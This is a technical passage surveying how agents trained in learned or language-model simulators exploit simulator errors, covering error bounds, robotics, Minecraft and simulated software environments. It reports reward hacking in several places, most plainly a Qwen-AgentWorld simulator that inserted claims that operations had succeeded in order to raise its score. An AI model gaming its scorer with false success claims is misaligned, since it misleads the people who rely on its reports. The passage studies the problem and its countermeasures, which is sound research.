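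A fixed tolerance of one day's earnings is strict for a long-lived business. A more natural choice may be h/10, which is 10% of the maximum return. The permitted error is then about 0.11/(h − 1).

| Effective horizon (steps) | Largest δ for a tolerance of 1 unit | Largest δ for a tolerance of 10% of the maximum return |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.01 | 0.011 |
| 31 | 0.0011 | 0.0037 |
| 101 | 0.0001 | 0.0011 |
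| 500 | 0.000004 | 0.0002 |

Even the looser standard is demanding at 500 steps. An error of 0.0002 means the simulator misplaces at most one five-thousandth of the probability in any situation, for any action. Estimating a single fifty-fifty chance with a standard error of 0.0002 takes about six million trials, and a shop involves many probabilities.

The loss from choosing the wrong policy can exceed the tolerance ε. A reversal counts only if one policy is better by more than ε in the simulator and the other is better by more than ε in reality. The wrong policy might score slightly higher in the simulator while the right one scores nearly 2ε higher in reality. At the edge of the safe horizon, a tolerance of 10% therefore still allows a loss of almost 20% of the maximum return.

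### Why practice may be better or worse

The bounds have to cover the most damaging errors of a given size, and most errors are less damaging. The researchers compared their bounds with actual reversals in a world with three states and an effective horizon of 10, using policies that differ in a single probability. One simulator had an error of δ = 0.81, but its worst reversal was 0.66 units, against a bound of 8.79. Another had a smaller error, 0.64, but a much larger reversal, 4.35 against a bound of 8.52. A third, which mixed the real probabilities with 30% random noise, produced no reversal. A computer search picked out the first two, so they are weak evidence about typical simulators, but they show that δ alone is a poor guide to the harm.

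Part of the problem is that δ is a maximum over all states and actions, including those that training never reaches. Suppose the simulator is accurate for prices up to $50 and wildly wrong above $1,000. Then δ may be close to 1, and the theorem gives no useful guarantee, even though that error can't affect an agent that can only choose prices between $20 and $50. In practice, when the agent's choices aren't restricted like this, it is hard to know in advance which states and actions training will reach.

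Total variation also treats all wrong predictions alike. If the real shop ends the day with $10,000.00 and the simulator predicts $10,000.01, the two distributions don't overlap, so δ = 1. For worlds with continuous quantities such as money or position, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) prefer the Wasserstein distance in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*. It measures how far one would have to move the probability to turn one distribution into the other, which here is one cent. If an extra dollar in the till never adds more than a dollar to future profit, a one-cent error every day changes the policy's value by at most about $1 over an effective horizon of 100 days. This is a much more sensible answer, but it depends on small differences having small consequences, which would not be the case if the shop's bank closed its account when the balance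 fell below $10,000.01.

In other respects, reality is harder than the theorems assume. The exploitation theorem and the safe horizon apply to worlds with a finite number of states, where the agent can observe which state it is in. The kettle agent can't observe what the neighbours would pay, so it has to infer it. In principle, one can treat the agent's beliefs about the neighbours as the state, but beliefs vary continuously, so the number of states would be infinite and the theorems still wouldn't apply.

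The mathematics also assumes that the real probabilities stay fixed while the agent changes its policy. Customers and rivals may instead change their behavior in response, a problem economists call the Lucas critique. The reward must also be correct, because the safe horizon limits only the harm from errors in the transition probabilities.

### Planning less far ahead

If long horizons magnify errors, one remedy is to train the agent with a shorter one. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) show that when the simulator comes from limited data, the horizon used to find a policy should often be shorter than the one the owner cares about.

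Their explanation is overfitting, which means fitting the accidents of the data instead of the underlying pattern. With γ = 0 the agent cares only about its immediate reward, so the simulator's predictions about what happens next can't mislead it. Apart from ties, only one policy can be optimal. As γ rises, the predictions matter more, and more policies could be optimal depending on what the simulator predicts. In a world with ten states and two actions, the number grows from 1 to at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. The more candidates there are, the more likely one is to look best by accident.

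Jiang and colleagues' bound on the resulting loss has two terms. When rewards are at most 1, the first is the true effective horizon minus the one used for planning, which represents the later rewards that the agent neglects. The second accounts for the harm from the inaccurate model. It grows at least as fast as the square of the planning horizon and shrinks as data accumulates. The best planning horizon is therefore usually an intermediate one. They tested this on 1,000 small random worlds and found the expected U-shaped curve, with losses falling at first as the planning horizon grew and then rising. With more data, the best horizon was longer.

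Combining the first term with Lobel and Parr's bound illustrates the trade-off. If the true horizon is 100 days and δ = 0.01, the guarantee is strongest when the agent plans about 42 days ahead. Even then it only rules out losses above 82 units out of 100, so a shorter horizon cannot make up for an inaccurate simulator.

A low discount factor γ can also defeat the purpose of the training. With γ = 0.9, a $100 profit 60 days away counts for 18 cents today, compared with $55 if γ = 0.99. An agent trained with the lower value will not accept a loss this week to win customers who come back in two months. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a compromise in which the agent learns how quickly errors build up around each state and plans further ahead where the model is more reliable. In the kettle shop, the agent could plan months ahead at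 familiar prices and only a few days ahead at new ones.

### Staying where the data is good

Another remedy is to discourage the agent from going where the simulator's predictions are uncertain. A common way to find these places is to train several models on the same records and see where their predictions differ. At $30, a price the shop has charged hundreds of times, five models might all predict about six sales. At $45, they might predict anything from none to six. The training program can then subtract a penalty from the reward at $45, so that training favours a policy of charging that price only if its predicted reward is much higher than that of the alternatives.

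MOReL, a method Kidambi and colleagues published in 2020, is stricter. When a simulated run enters a highly uncertain region, MOReL moves it to an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave. According to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, the method has strong guarantees on how far the resulting policy can fall short of the best one, but Kidambi and colleagues never formally defined the exploitation they were guarding against.

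This pessimism tends to keep the agent close to what the shop already does, so if $45 is the best price, the agent may never charge it. The approach also depends on recognising uncertainty, which can fail when models learn from the same confounded records, such as those of an owner who always raised prices before holidays. The models' predictions can then agree and all be wrong.

Kearns and Singh's agent instead seeks out what it doesn't know. This makes sense when the agent can still act in the real world and learn from what happens. Pessimism suits an agent that will get no more real data before someone relies on it.

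### Matching values instead of details

The exact form of the lemma suggests that a simulator only needs to be accurate about things that affect future rewards. Grimm and colleagues developed this idea in 2020 as the value equivalence principle. Planning methods repeatedly estimate the value of a state by adding the immediate reward to the discounted expected value of the next state, a calculation called a Bellman update. For a chosen set of policies and ways of valuing states, two models are value-equivalent if they give the same Bellman update for every combination of the two.

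Suppose the real shop sells four or six kettles with equal probability, while the simulator always predicts five. The two distributions don't overlap, so δ = 1, the worst possible score. But if each unsold kettle is worth the same amount, the expected value of tomorrow's stock is the same in both, so the simulator predicts that value exactly. The prediction fails if the shop has only five kettles left, because the simulator never includes a sixth customer who leaves empty-handed.

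Dann and colleagues give a similar example, in which a television in the background shows random static. A model trained to predict everything may waste capacity on the static, while one that ignores it can still give the right value for every policy. They also warn that getting only the best achievable value right doesn't ensure that the agent learns the right policy. Two simulated shops may have the same maximum profit, but one reaches it at a price of $28 and the other at $32.

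The weakness of value equivalence is that someone has to choose which policies and values to preserve, but training then produces new policies. Including every possible policy would solve this but bring back much of the difficulty of building an accurate simulator.

### Training the simulator against an adversary

Dann and colleagues try to anticipate the new policies. They treat the building of a simulator as a game between two players. One looks for the policy whose real and simulated values differ the most, and the other adjusts the simulator to reduce that difference. In symbols, the aim is

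min over M̂ of max over π of |V_π(M) − V_π(M̂)|,

where M is the real world and M̂ is the simulator. Ordinary training of a simulator minimises the average prediction error on recorded data instead, which can leave rare but exploitable errors in place.

Searching directly for the worst policy takes a lot of computation, so the developers replace the search with an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. A second network, the critic, estimates how far the simulator's next-step predictions are from reality. An agent receives this estimated error as its reward and learns to go where the simulator is most wrong. The developers collect real data there, retrain the simulator and repeat.

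Dann and colleagues call the two searches formally dual, but their theorem proves only that the largest difference in value is at most a constant times the largest total error the agent can collect. A policy that collects many errors may still have nearly the right value if the errors cancel out, so the agent can spend time on faults that don't matter.

Their guarantees also depend on how well the data covers the policies of interest. If a policy spends a tenth of its time at prices that make up a thousandth of the records, the guarantee becomes about a hundred times weaker. The error-seeking agent is mainly meant to fill such gaps in the data.

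Dann and colleagues compared prediction errors on five control tasks, such as swinging a pendulum and making a simulated cheetah run. In the regions where small errors matter most, their method reduced the error by a factor of 1.55 to 2.2. However, the comparison model learned only from the initial data, which deliberately contained few examples from those regions, while theirs could collect more. We therefore can't tell how much of the improvement came from the method and how much from better data.

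In a second, fairer experiment, each method collected its own data for a million steps, and the researchers then trained new policies entirely in the resulting simulators. Policies trained in the adversarial simulator came close to the best possible performance on all four tasks, while those trained in the rival simulator failed on three. The "real world" in these tests was itself a physics simulator, MuJoCo, where mistakes do no physical damage.

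For a shop, the same procedure would mean charging real customers the prices for which the simulator's predictions are most uncertain, including some that lose money. At one price a day, a million steps would also take about 2,700 years, so a single shop would have to use far less data or pool its records with those of many other shops.

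## Experiments with robots and games

The bounds describe the worst case for training in an inaccurate simulator. To find out what happens in practice, researchers train a policy in a simulator and then run it in a different environment. Robots and video games suit this test because success is easy to see, such as whether a robot stays on its feet. Physical trials are slow, so some researchers test in a second simulator instead, which gives weaker evidence about the real world.

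### Noise, random textures and a learned copy of Doom

Roboticists long distrusted simulators. Rodney Brooks thought it nearly certain that programs that worked well on simulated robots would fail completely on real ones, partly because real sensors are unreliable. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995) tested such worries in *Noise and the reality gap*, using the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 cm across.

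Jakobi and colleagues wrote equations for the wheels and sensors of a Khepera robot and set the constants from measurements of a real one. An evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly copies the better controllers with small random changes, then developed neural networks for two tasks: exploring a small arena without hitting anything, and driving towards a lamp. They ran the algorithm five times per task at each of three noise levels in the simulator: none, the amount they had measured on the real robot, and double that amount. They then loaded the controllers onto the real Khepera. How closely its behaviour matched the simulation depended on the simulated noise, and the match was very good when that noise was realistic.

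One likely reason is that a controller developed without noise can come to rely on a sensor giving exactly the same reading every time, which no real sensor does. The researchers judged the match subjectively and noted that the Khepera is probably far easier to simulate than many other robots.

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network to locate objects on a table from a single camera image, using only crude simulated images. For each image, a program varied the noise, chose new colours and patterns for the objects, table, floor and robot, moved the camera and the lights, and added up to ten irrelevant objects. This technique is called domain randomisation. The hope is that a network that can handle enough different simulated worlds will also handle the real one, as just another variation.

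The network located eight simple shapes in 480 webcam photographs with an average error of about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. That was accurate enough for a robot arm to grasp objects among clutter. The network only locates objects, so the experiment tests the robot's vision more than its policy.

Domain randomisation works best for features that shouldn't affect the answer. Tobin and colleagues randomised the colour of each object but kept its size and shape. The designer of a simulated kettle shop could randomise customers' names in the same way. Customers' response to price is harder to handle this way, because the best price depends on it. An agent trained on many possible responses may learn a compromise price or, if it can remember earlier sales, learn to work out which kind of customers it has. Neither helps much if real customers' responses fall outside the range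 the designer thought of.

People wrote these simulators by hand. Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018) instead trained neural networks to imitate a fireball-dodging level of VizDoom, a version of the shooting game Doom. The networks predicted what the player would see next and whether the player would die. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a small controller entirely inside this learned game, then tested it in the original. According to the conference version, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), the controller survived for an average of 918 time steps in the learned game and 1,092 in the original, well above the 750 needed to count as solving it.

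The controller did better in the original game because Ha and Schmidhuber had deliberately made the learned game harder. They raised its "temperature", which makes the predictions more random, and found that this helped stop the controller from exploiting the model's imperfections. Randomness probably helps because a trick that relies on a precise series of wrong predictions no longer works reliably when the predictions vary. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the case under the heading "Playing the Model, Not the Game", which describes model exploitation well.

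### Dreamer 4

Minecraft is a much larger test. To find a diamond, a player has to gather wood and make a series of better tools, which takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. An earlier agent, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), learned to find diamonds by playing the game itself for up to 100 million steps. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained its successor, Dreamer 4, without letting it play the game. They used only 2,541 hours of recordings of paid human players, together with the players' keystrokes and mouse movements.

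Dreamer 4 first learns a world model, which predicts the next video frame from recent frames and the player's actions. The same network then learns to imitate the human players on 20 tasks, such as making a particular tool, and to predict when a task is complete. This prediction supplies the reward. Finally, the policy practises inside the world model, which stays fixed. Each run starts from a recorded moment and continues in predicted frames. A penalty discourages the policy from straying far from human play, much as pessimistic methods keep a pricing agent near familiar prices.

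Hafner and colleagues used selected clips of players succeeding to teach the policy, but kept those clips out of the world model's training to avoid making its predictions too optimistic. A simulator trained mostly on successes may predict success whatever the agent does.

The researchers then ran the agent in the actual game 1,000 times, for an hour each, in new random worlds. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of the games and an iron pickaxe in 29%, but found a diamond in only 0.7%. An agent that only imitated the players, built on Google's Gemma 3 model, made an iron pickaxe in 11%. Practice in the world model carried over to the actual game, where the agent was faster and more successful than Dreamer 4's own imitation policy, especially with the harder items.

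The 20-minute plan came from the researchers, who gave the agent a fixed sequence of tasks during the test, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent can learn a plan that long this way. With the discount factor they used, γ = 0.997, the effective horizon is about 333 steps, or 17 seconds of play.

Hafner and colleagues also checked the world model by having a person play inside it. The player completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with only 5 in the best earlier model. In that earlier model, a player who placed a few blocks would soon see large structures that nobody had built. But Dreamer 4's model uses only the last 9.6 seconds of play, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change by themselves.

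Minecraft is easier to copy than a market in one respect, because its rules stay the same however the agent plays.

### Robot arms trained in generated video

Robot researchers now use a similar method. They take a large network that generates video and train it to show what happens when a robot arm makes a given movement. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li et al., 2026) describes how such models, once used mainly to check or compare possible actions, now serve as simulated environments for training policies.

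The usual mistake is to show a failed attempt as a success. For example, a gripper closes just beside a cup, but the generated video shows it lifting the cup. In *World-VLA-Loop*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026) blamed this on the training data, since most robot recordings show successful attempts, so they also collected near misses. After preliminary training on 35,000 simulated recordings, their model needed only 80 to 100 recordings of each new task. The model also predicted whether the attempt succeeded, and they used this prediction as the reward.

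In a real-world test, the model's video showed the correct outcome for 90% of recorded attempts when its training included near misses, but for only 54% when it did not.

Liu and colleagues then trained a policy for a real arm to place a cup on a plate and push a cube into a dustpan. In training, the policy saw one real image at the start of each attempt and images generated by the video model after that. The researchers tested the trained policy on the physical arm, recorded its new successes and mistakes, and used these to improve the video model. They then trained the policy again from its original starting point in the improved model. The table gives the number of successes in 30 physical attempts.

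| Task | Before practice | After training in the first model | After training in the improved model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place the cup | 4 | 11 | 15 |
| Push the cube | 8 | 12 | 16 |

The total gain on the cup task is unlikely to be due to chance, but the smaller steps, such as the rise from 8 to 12, could well be, so the benefit of the second round is uncertain. Even after both rounds, the arm failed about half the time.

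In the first round, the policy for the cube learned to move in front of the cube instead of pushing it properly, because the video model didn't correctly predict what would happen. Liu and colleagues call this reward hacking, but it is closer to model exploitation, since the simulated world behaved wrongly. Recordings of the policy's behaviour on the physical robot helped correct the error. People therefore had to keep returning to the robot, though far less often than if all the practice had taken place there.

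The video also gets worse as it goes on. Liu and colleagues measured its quality by peak signal-to-noise ratio, which falls as the generated frames differ more from the real ones. The ratio was 23.6 decibels at 200 frames, 22.2 at 250 and 20.2 at 300, a drop that corresponds to roughly double the squared error. The researchers report severe degradation after about 300 frames but give no measurements beyond that point. Their shorter tasks need about 220 frames, and they left out a harder set that needs 300 to 400 because the video became too blurry to train on.

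### An audit of a simulated walking robot

Training a four-legged robot requires a simulator that stays accurate while the robot keeps its balance. The Robotic World Model is a neural network that imitates ANYmal D, a robot with 12 motorised joints. Fifty times a second, it uses the robot's recent movements and joint commands to predict 45 numbers, including the body's speed and the angle of each joint. Its developers train walking policies on runs of 100 predicted steps, or two seconds.

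In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) independently checked this system, mostly on a 2017 laptop. The developers had published their code, one trained copy of the simulator, and 200 seconds of recorded walking. Singh rebuilt the network, confirmed that it performed exactly the same calculations as the published code, and trained new simulators on the recording.

Singh then trained a policy in each of three rebuilt simulators and tested it in a model of the robot built in MuJoCo, the physics simulator that Dann and colleagues also used. The rebuilt simulators were accurate on parts of the recording not used to train them, but all three policies fell in every one of their 80 test episodes. A policy trained in the published simulator fell in 10% of episodes, and the developers' finished policy fell in one of 80.

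Choosing by simulated reward alone would have favored the wrong policies. The three policies that always fell earned simulated rewards of 3.8 to 5.1, while the policy from the published simulator earned 2.1.

This is partly because the robot never falls in the recording. The rebuilt simulators had no falls to learn from, so they almost never predicted one. At most 0.2% of simulated episodes ended in a fall. Even when Singh gave the simulators the true movements leading up to falls in MuJoCo, they predicted no more than 12% of those falls. A policy could therefore learn movements that would topple the robot in MuJoCo and lose no reward for them in the rebuilt simulators.

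But the missing falls can't be the whole explanation, because the published simulator also failed to predict all eight falls that Singh tried it on, and policies trained in it could still walk. The failed policies' states and commands were 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the recorded training data as those of the developers' policy, compared with 1.9 times for the policy from the published simulator. The recording also covered only about an eighth of the speeds and turns that the policies had to practise.

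The three rebuilt simulators also lacked the published system's penalty for uncertain predictions. Singh added the penalty to another rebuilt simulator, but one policy trained there stood still and another fell in every episode. Singh didn't test each possible cause separately, so we don't know how much the lack of falls contributed.

The records of a shop that has never driven away its regular customers have the same kind of gap.

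### Accurate predictions, useless policies

Singh's other experiments show that next-step accuracy can be a very poor guide to how well a simulator does when it has to continue from its own predictions, as it does during policy training. In one, he compared training the simulator always from recorded states with making it continue from its own predictions for eight steps. Training on recorded states gave 10% less error at the next step, but twice as much after two seconds and five times as much after seven. In another, he removed 30% of the network's connections. At the next step, the smaller network kept 90% of its advantage over a forecast of no change, but it kept only 39% after two seconds, and after seven seconds it was worse than that forecast.

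Testing eight steps ahead was a much better guide to the error at two seconds, but it still didn't show which simulators were good for training policies. In his last experiment, finished in November 2026, Singh gave the published simulator small amounts of further training on data from the MuJoCo robot. All 18 resulting copies predicted that robot's movements better than the original, both one step and eight steps ahead. But in 13 of them, including the three with the lowest next-step error, most of the policies trained there failed to walk properly. At the original learning rate, 20 small updates were enough to make a simulator unsuitable for training policies.

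This is a full-scale version of the mismatch that Lambert and colleagues deliberately produced with a pole on a cart. As the exploitation theorem implies, a simulator that is accurate on recorded commands can still score a worse policy above a better one.

Singh found that a better check was to run a trusted policy inside the simulator and see whether the robot still walked normally. Across the original simulator and its 18 copies, this check agreed well with how policies trained in each one later performed. This was a secondary result, though, and the study's main planned comparisons were inconclusive. Because the copies all came from one simulator, the check may mostly measure how much each copy differs from the original. A developer building a first simulator may also not have a trusted policy to run.

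The audit used no physical robot. The original recording came from one simulator, and the policies fell in another, MuJoCo. Singh built the MuJoCo robot by hand and had to replace the original model of its motors with a simpler one. When Singh replayed the recorded commands, the robot's movements drifted so far from the recording that after two seconds they were less accurate than a forecast of no change. The developers' policy did walk in MuJoCo, so walking there was possible, but a less robust policy might fall there and still walk in the simulator that produced the recording. The audit is good evidence that accurate predictions don't guarantee useful training, but it doesn't show how often the policies would fall on a real ANYmal.

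### Comparing simulated and real rankings

Training a policy in every candidate simulator takes a long time, so researchers often make do with the ranking test, which compares the success rates of existing policies in the simulator and in reality.

The usual measure is the Pearson correlation. If sᵢ is policy i's simulated success rate, qᵢ is its real one, and s̄ and q̄ are the averages, then

r = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(qᵢ − q̄) / √[Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ(qᵢ − q̄)²].

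The result is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line, −1 if they lie on a falling one, and about 0 if there is no linear relationship. Four policies for a robot arm can serve as an example.

| Policy | Real success rate | Simulated success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 15% |
| B | 20% | 25% |
| C | 80% | 95% |
| D | 90% | 85% |

The real average is 50%, so the differences from it are −40, −30, 30 and 40 points. The simulated average is 55%, and the differences are −40, −30, 40 and 30. Multiplying each real difference by its simulated counterpart and adding the results gives 1,600 + 900 + 1,200 + 1,200 = 4,900. The squared differences add up to 5,000 in each column, so r = 4,900/5,000 = 0.98.

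This correlation looks excellent, but the simulator ranks C first, although D is better by 10 points in reality. The correlation is high mainly because A and B are so much worse than the others. Correlation also doesn't reflect constant errors, so adding 5 points to every simulated score would leave r unchanged.

For this reason, researchers often report a second number, the mean maximum rank violation. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) explains that this measure weights each pair of policies ranked in the wrong order by the difference between their real success rates. It takes the largest such difference for each policy and averages these over all the policies, so a perfect ranking scores 0. Here the largest differences are 0, 0, 10 and 10 points, which average 5 points, or 0.05.

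Several studies from 2025 reported that learned video models can rank robot policies usefully. *WorldEval* (2025) trained such a model on 1,400 recordings of real robots and found that its results correlated strongly with real success rates. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, found that their model preserved the relative order of different policies, although it still could not reliably show realistic contact with objects. *RLVR-World* (2025) compared four versions of robot policies on tasks with drawers, and its video models predicted the real success rates more closely than hand-written simulators did.

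*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports the highest correlation, 0.983, with a mean maximum rank violation of only 0.002. It tested six policies in 90 matched sessions each. But the model received the first image and then the whole sequence of actions that the policy had taken. The policy never had to react to a generated image, as it would in training, so a mistake in the video couldn't lead it to make further mistakes.

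Other tests are easier in different ways. *RoboScape* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.953, but it compares versions of a single policy saved at different points in training. Such versions may differ widely in skill, which would make them easier to rank. Both *RoboScape* and *DreamTrue* (2026) used a physics simulator as the reference. *DreamTrue* reports a rank correlation, which compares only the order of the scores, of 0.937 over 24 combinations of task, difficulty and policy. An older video model, tested for comparison, overrated weak policies in particular because it showed failed grasps as successes.

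*Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) tested three policies on a real robot, with only five attempts per policy on each task. The tasks were easier in both of the study's video models than on the real robot. Five attempts are too few to separate policies of similar quality, and with only three policies, even a high correlation can arise by chance.

A person or another AI model usually watches each generated video and decides whether the robot succeeded, and this scorer can also be wrong, even when the video is accurate. The *RLVR-World* researchers tried using a vision-language model, which can interpret images, but it was so unreliable that they used people instead. Liu and colleagues tested such a model on videos from their own simulator, and it judged 84% correctly on two sets of tasks but only 58% on a third. A low correlation may therefore come from the scorer, in which case improving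 the simulated physics wouldn't fix it.

A simulator that ranks the tested policies well may still misjudge others, as *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) also warns. Suppose someone trains a fifth policy, E, in the simulator from the example. E finds a movement that the video model always shows as a success, so it scores 100% in the simulator but succeeds only 10% of the time on the real arm. Adding E reduces the correlation from 0.98 to 0.54, although the simulator hasn't changed. Anyone training in a simulator therefore has to include policies trained there in the comparison, and repeat the real trials as training produces new policies.

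## Experiments with software agents trained on simulated computers and tools

A software agent sends text to a program and gets text back, such as the contents of a file, a booking system's reply or the list of buttons on a web page. A language model can write these replies without the program running. Since 2025, several groups have trained agents on replies written this way and then tested the agents on working software. The agents usually improved, but the simulator's accuracy was only one of several possible reasons.

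### How a language model imitates a computer

Suppose the kettle shop's agent uses a stock system with two commands, one to show how many kettles are available and one to reserve kettles for a customer. To replace this system with a language model, the builder writes a prompt that describes the commands and the format of their replies. The prompt may also include the shop's rules, a starting state (35 kettles, none reserved) and a recorded session as an example. When the agent sends a command to reserve three kettles, the training program adds it to the prompt. The language model writes "Reserved 3", and the program passes this reply to the agent and keeps both messages in the transcript.

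No program stores the number of free kettles, so if the agent later asks for it, the model has to find the starting figure and every reservation in the transcript and work out that the answer is 32. When the session ends, the same model, another model or an ordinary program sets the reward.

Li and colleagues used OpenAI's o4-mini as the simulator. In their example from an airline's customer-service desk, the agent requests a customer's details, which appear nowhere in the prompt. o4-mini reasons that it will have to make them up, then writes a profile with an email address, a date of birth, a credit card and the reservation number from earlier in the session. Because the invented profile fits the conversation, the agent can carry on practising.

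The prompt can also specify problems that are awkward to set up on a real machine. In an example from *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), by the Qwen Team at Alibaba, the simulator has to imitate a Linux computer with only 2 GB of free disk space. A large software package must download normally and then fail while unpacking, and a later check must show that the disk is full.

### Simia

In Li and colleagues' system, Simia, GPT-5 and o4-mini first wrote complete sessions, including the customer's requests, the agent's reasoning and commands, and the software's replies. They used about 5,000 recorded customer-service sessions as patterns for 90,000 invented ones. Smaller models learned to imitate the agent's part. Some of these smaller models then practised by trial and error, while o4-mini wrote the software's replies and gave a score of 1 for success or 0 for failure at the end of each session.

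The table shows average scores on τ²-Bench (airline and shop customer-service cases) and OfficeBench (tasks that involve several office programs).

| Agent and test | Before training | After imitating recorded sessions | After imitating invented sessions | After simulated practice as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, τ²-Bench | 23.8 | 35.7 | 49.3 | 51.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, τ²-Bench | 14.7 | 30.4 | 40.1 | 42.8 |
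| Qwen2.5-7B, OfficeBench | 19.2 | 25.9 | 42.6 | 49.6 |

Most of the improvement came from imitation. The models that wrote the invented sessions are much better at these tasks (GPT-5 scores 67.6 on τ²-Bench), so the small models were partly learning from stronger ones. Simulated practice added 2 to 3 points on τ²-Bench and 7 on OfficeBench. Judging by the percentages, the OfficeBench test seems to have only about 106 tasks, in which case 7 points is seven or eight tasks.

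Both tests ran on the benchmarks' own working software, although GPT-4.1 played the customers in τ²-Bench. Each of the simulator's prompts contained a recorded session of a similar kind, which gave it some information about what it was imitating. For OfficeBench, the recordings covered only tasks that use one program, while the test tasks used two or three, so the agent was tested on harder tasks than those it had practised.

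### DreamGym

Simulated practice has a larger role in DreamGym, which Chen, Zhao and colleagues at Meta and several universities describe in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (2025). They trained a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, to imitate three environments. WebShop is a mock online shop with 1.18 million real products, ALFWorld is a text game about household chores, and WebArena is a set of working copies of websites such as a shop, a forum and a code-hosting service.

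The simulator writes a short list of the links, buttons and text on each page instead of the full page. Its prompt contains the task, the session so far and a few similar steps from earlier sessions. It reasons about the expected result of the agent's action, then writes the next page and the reward, which is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise.

The same model also generates new tasks by writing harder variations of tasks that the agent sometimes completes and sometimes fails. To find tasks with mixed results, the training program calculates the variance of the rewards over several attempts. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p), which is highest when the agent succeeds half the time.

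A simulator that is given the agent's task may make the task too easy. In one published example, the agent has to find a message in a software project's history. The simulated page has a button that opens the change log and a badge that shows the total number of changes. The agent clicks the badge. In its reasoning, the simulator treats the badge as a button and the click as the intended action, so it shows the list of changes. A real website might have done nothing. An agent trained on such pages could learn to click on anything that seems relevant.

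### Checking the 40% claim

Chen and colleagues report that training in DreamGym followed by a little practice in the real environment improves performance by over 40% compared with real practice alone, while using less than 10% of the real data. They tested three agents with two training algorithms in each environment, and the table averages the six success rates.

| Environment | 80,000 real steps | DreamGym only | DreamGym, then 5,000 real steps |
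|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 64.2% | 62.5% | 70.2% |
| ALFWorld | 69.5% | 63.9% | 70.9% |
| WebArena | 6.4% | 11.8% | 12.2% |

The gain exceeds 40% only on WebArena, where the agents went from completing an average of about 11 of the 165 test tasks to completing 20, which is still a very low success rate. In the other two environments, the largest relative gain for any agent was 15%, and in three of the twelve comparisons, training only in the real environment did slightly better. The text also says that agents trained only in DreamGym succeed on more than 30% of WebArena tasks, but the highest figure in the results is 14.5%. A relative improvement of more than 30% over the other methods would fit the results.

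The WebArena comparison is also weak because real practice went badly there. In the conference version, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report that they could run only four servers at once, that some sessions did not run properly, and that WebArena's own scoring program misjudged some tasks. They kept the faulty sessions in the training data. DreamGym avoided these problems, which is an advantage, but we can learn little from the comparison about how well simulated practice compares with real practice that works.

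The 5,000 real steps are about 6% of the 80,000 that the rival method used, but this figure leaves out the data used to train the simulators. The researchers trained each simulator on 3,600 to 5,200 recorded sessions from the environment it imitated. At roughly ten steps per session, these recordings add 36,000 to 52,000 real steps, bringing the total to between half and 70% of what the rival method used. Many of the recordings were already public and so easy to obtain, but the comparison would have been fairer if the rival method had also learned from them before it started practising.

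The results on WebShop are more convincing. Agents trained only in DreamGym scored within 2 points of those trained on the original software, and 5,000 further steps on the original software added almost 8 points. On ALFWorld, agents trained only in DreamGym scored nearly 6 points lower than those trained on the original software, and the same small amount of further training made up the difference. On WebArena, the further training added almost nothing. All the final tests ran in the original environments, which are working software but have no real shoppers.

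Chen and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed. Without newly invented tasks, success fell from 63.9% to 57.3% on WebShop and from 13.3% to 7.3% on WebArena. Without step-by-step reasoning in the simulator, success fell to 55.8% on WebShop and 7.3% on WebArena. Varied tasks therefore seem to matter about as much as the simulator's reasoning.

Chen and colleagues argue that a simulator doesn't have to copy the real environment exactly, as long as its rewards are correct and its transitions are consistent with that environment. But their proof measures consistency by δ, the worst-case error from the simulation lemma, which is a very strict measure of how closely the simulator copies the environment. For a task with an effective horizon of ten steps and a single reward of 1, the guarantee is useless unless δ is below about 0.003. They say the errors can be very small in practice,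 but they checked the simulator's replies only by having GPT-4o rate 100 sessions. The case for DreamGym therefore rests on the test results, not the proof.

### Qwen-AgentWorld

The Qwen Team trained its simulators on more than 10 million recorded sessions from seven kinds of environment, including command lines, search engines, phones and business tools that agents reach through MCP, a common standard for connecting language models to software. In the last stage of training, a language model scored most of the simulator's replies, and the simulator learned to hack this reward by adding remarks to its output saying that the operation had succeeded and that every field was correct. In response, the team had ordinary programs check some of the replies and gave the scoring model stricter instructions.

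To measure accuracy, the team took 2,170 steps from recorded sessions and had GPT-5.2 compare each simulated reply with the real one. The larger Qwen-AgentWorld model scored 58.7 out of 100, slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.3. It scored 68.2 on MCP tools but only 37.8 on search, which required knowing what was on the web. Each test step followed a real history, so these scores don't measure how errors build up when the simulator continues from its own replies.

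The team then used this model to train agents with 35 billion parameters. The first two rows of the table are tests for OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that handles email, files and scheduling. The others test the use of MCP tools.

| Test | Before practice | Practice in the comparison simulator | Practice in the preferred simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claw-Eval | 65.4 | 66.7 | 69.7 |
| QwenClawBench | 47.9 | 47.8 | 55.0 |
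| Tool Decathlon | 32.4 | 31.5 | 36.1 |
| MCPMark | 21.5 | 24.6 | 33.8 |

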